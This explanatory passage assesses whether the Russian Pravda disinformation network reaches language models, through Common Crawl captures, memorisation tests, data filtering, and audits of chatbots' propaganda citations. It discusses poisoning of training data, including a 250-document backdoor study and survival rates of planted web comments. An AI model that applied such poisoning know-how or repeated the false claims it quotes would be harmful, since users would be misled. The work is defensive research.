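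NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who makes fake news sites and whose stories the network has spread. He told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark shows that people in the same circles had the idea of influencing AI, but NewsGuard does not describe him as one of the network's operators.

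Other facts fit less well with the idea that the network targets language models. It started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably not created to influence chatbots. Its sites give crawlers a complete list of their pages, but ordinary publishers also do this to help search engines, and Viginum found that the network works hard to rank well in searches. Automated reposting is also so cheap that the operators may not need many readers. The public evidence supports the American Sunlight Project's statement that the network "appears" to target language models, but not NewsGuard's claim to have "confirmed" this.

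### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Pravda network's pages can affect pretraining only if a crawler saves them and a developer keeps them in the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the most direct attempt to check this. It found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

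They think the crawler began to treat the domain as more valuable. Common Crawl favors domains that other sites link to, and links from Wikipedia may have helped. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, identified 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The network's claims can also enter training data through Wikipedia's own text, which most developers use, because an editor who relies on a Pravda article may repeat its claims there.

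Even after a thousandfold increase, 40,000 pages is about one in 50,000 of the pages in a single snapshot of 2 billion. DFRLab nevertheless says the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. But the pages cover many subjects. NewsGuard has catalogued 207 false claims on the network, so even if every archived page repeated one of them, the average claim would have about 190 pages. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents about a single claim.

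DFRLab supports its warning with a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of several sizes. A backdoor is an unusual response that a model gives only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Most of the network's claims differ from a backdoor because ordinary reporting in the training text contradicts them, while no other training text shows a different response to the trigger.

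The risk is therefore greatest for claims that few others have written about, and in languages with little text. DFRLab's count of English pages does not cover those languages.

### What a Llama model could recite

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned Pravda's articles, because it had no suitable model that was recent enough. Its researchers wanted a large base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further into a chatbot, because chatbots are less likely to recite their training data. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its text. They therefore tested the model on older propaganda, giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original words.

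| Text | In Common Crawl by the end of 2023 | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 about alleged US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |

The comparison suggests that the number of copies of a text matters more than the number of pages a site gets into the archive. Nearly 10,000 pages spread over thousands of articles may include only one or two copies of each, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models almost never reproduce text that appears only once in their training data. If the number of copies does matter more, a campaign that places one article on many sites would be more effective than one that publishes many articles on one site.

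But the result has other possible explanations, because Meta deduplicates and filters web pages before training. If the 17 captures were all of RT's own page, deduplication should have reduced them to one, and the model probably learned the article from reprints elsewhere. Meta's filters may also have removed Reliable Russian News entirely, in which case the number of copies did not affect the result. DFRLab concludes only that content in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data.

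The test also measures only recitation, so it could miss a Doppelgänger claim that Llama absorbed without being able to recite any page that made it. The comparison sets one RT article that Llama could recite against a whole site, so it does not show how often Llama could recite RT's other articles. A stronger test would use a model with public training data, count the copies of many propaganda articles, and measure both recitation and answers to questions with search off. To test the Pravda network itself, the model's training data would have to include web text from 2025 or later.

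DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media through sites posing as independent outlets. Common Crawl had saved many of their pages, but those the researchers checked contained no article text because the sites load articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. Press releases on the same sites do not need JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one almost word for word. It was an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. Companies usually send a press release to many sites at once, so repetition may have helped here too.

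There is stronger evidence that openly published state media affects training. A 2026 study in *Nature*, focused on China, found that state-coordinated media in training data influences how models discuss politics. In an article for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, the researchers explain that this text enters training data as other outlets and sites repeat it, which can happen without anyone targeting AI. In a follow-up on the website solomonmg, one of the researchers gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media. These models completed the second half much more often than the models in the original study had.

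### Keeping the network out of training data

Developers can remove the network's pages before training if they know the addresses. The Latvian company Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they deleted pages in every language from blocked domains, including those of the Pravda network and Russian outlets under EU sanctions. They regard compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation.

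The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team sorted it into 200 topics based on which words tend to occur together. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

They argue that Russian should be treated differently because Russian law suppresses one side. Since March 2022, publicly opposing the war has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, so Russian pages on the subject are much more likely to repeat the state's position than to reflect what people think. A model trained on these pages would learn the view that is most common on a censored web.

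However, the topic filter also deletes independent Russian journalism and harmless pages on history, and the team acknowledges that the model may miss cultural nuances. Blocking domains is more precise, but it misses copies on other sites and any domains the network adds later. Bergmanis and colleagues did not measure whether either step changed the model's answers, and they warn that the model may still repeat some Russian propaganda.

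A developer's ordinary filters also remove most planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates, using a method called HalfLife, that 5.5% of planted web comments captured by a text extractor would survive curation. That is about 0.13% of all the pages an attacker might try.

### What the chatbot audits found

Most reports that chatbots repeat Pravda's claims are about retrieval. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots for its March 2025 report, and one cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. Pretraining takes months, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching. NewsGuard writes that the network is infiltrating the data chatbots retrieve, but the same report describes LLM grooming as saturating training data. Some press coverage dropped the distinction between retrieval and training, as in Meduza's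 headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three questions for each claim. One question was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. In total, 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that spread a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that do not cite sources.

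For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about seven weeks after that report. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They attribute the references to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so searches find mostly unreliable pages.

Later audits had mixed results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for ISD, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used a program to generate questions from documented propaganda and news, and found substantially lower rates than the earlier small studies had suggested. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the nonprofit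 Global Disinformation Index, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence.

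| Audit | Questions about | Answers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims from the network | 450 | Repeating the claim, with or without a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, 10 of them obscure | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | 300 | Citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
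| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 per model | Repeating the claim, even to dispute it | About 70% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that the Ukrainian president blocked Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted that premise. Alyukov and colleagues reused this claim and four others from NewsGuard but asked about them neutrally. They asked whether Zelensky had banned the network and requested a yes or no. DW, the German broadcaster, obtained unpublished NewsGuard figures showing wrong answers to about 16% of neutral and leading questions, half the headline rate. Wording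 had a similar effect on citations in the ISD study, where Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

The timing may also have helped the chatbots in the later test. By April 2025, NewsGuard's report and the news stories about it were online, so a search for the same claims could find pages that refuted them.

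The obscurity of the subject also matters. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers referred to a Pravda site. All 34 references came in answers to the 10 more obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Greene and Shapiro likewise found that propaganda was particularly rare in answers to questions that resemble ordinary searches about Ukraine. GDI used only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention, so its 70% figure measures what happens in a data void, not how often people ask such questions.

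GDI's 70% figure also includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, while Mistral once simply answered yes. GDI counted both answers as repeating the claim.

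Data voids and grooming could both be at work, although Alyukov and colleagues treat them as competing explanations. A network that reposts everything will fill many voids even if nobody planned it, and its operators could also invent stories that no reliable outlet will cover. The researchers argue against deliberate targeting because the network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. Their audit also cannot show whether grooming has worked on training data, since cited pages show only what a chatbot retrieved.

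The Pravda network was also not the main cause of the false answers in their study. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that referred to one, and most of those disputed the claim or described it as unverified.

Language explains much of the high figure from Latvia. The same assistants cited hostile-state sources more than eight times as often in Russian as in Latvian, and during Sweden's 2026 election the rate in Russian was 20.9%. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across seven languages, with chatbots failing to refute false claims more than half of the time in Russian and Chinese. The ISD study found little difference between languages, but it compared English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, none of which has a web dominated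 by Russian state media. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions only in English.

In Latvia, hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids do not explain the result. Russian state media publish a great deal on those subjects, and their pages are easy to fetch. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media do neither. The answers in Latvia were generally factual, so the 34.6% measures exposure to state sources, not the rate of false claims. But the assistants rarely told users that a source was state-owned.

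The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile-state citations in Latvia and two links in the whole ISD study. It looks more important in the audits by NewsGuard and by Alyukov and colleagues partly because both used questions based on its stories. When people ask chatbots ordinary questions about the news, openly state-run Russian outlets are a larger source of Kremlin material than the network.

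The 416 answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues come from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, so a different set of 13 could have produced a very different rate. Repeating a question is still useful because a chatbot's answers vary. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, it gave answers ranging from no evidence of a Russian takeover to a takeover stated as fact. Greene and Shapiro designed their audit to address both problems by sampling questions automatically and accounting for variation between answers. It provides the best evidence on how often English-speaking users would meet such propaganda in ordinary use, though it does not contradict the high rates in Russian or in data voids.

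Audits also go out of date, and they do not always test what the public uses. After the think tank Demos reported that chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, Mistral told Euronews (2026) that its raw models differ from its finished assistant. OpenAI said that Demos had used a developer-only model, since retired. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that 52% of answers either repeated a Pravda claim or failed to address it. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported 24% on the same measure in May, although the claims tested may have been different.

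### Blocking sites at the search stage

A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving known propaganda sites without retraining the model. GDI tried this with Claude, blocking 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

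Such a list would not be enough, probably in part because other sites repost the articles. In the ISD study, researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German about alleged war crimes by Ukrainian forces, and it cited an English-language RT article that made the accusation. The link led to azerbaycan.com, which had republished the article, so blocking RT's own site would not have kept it out.
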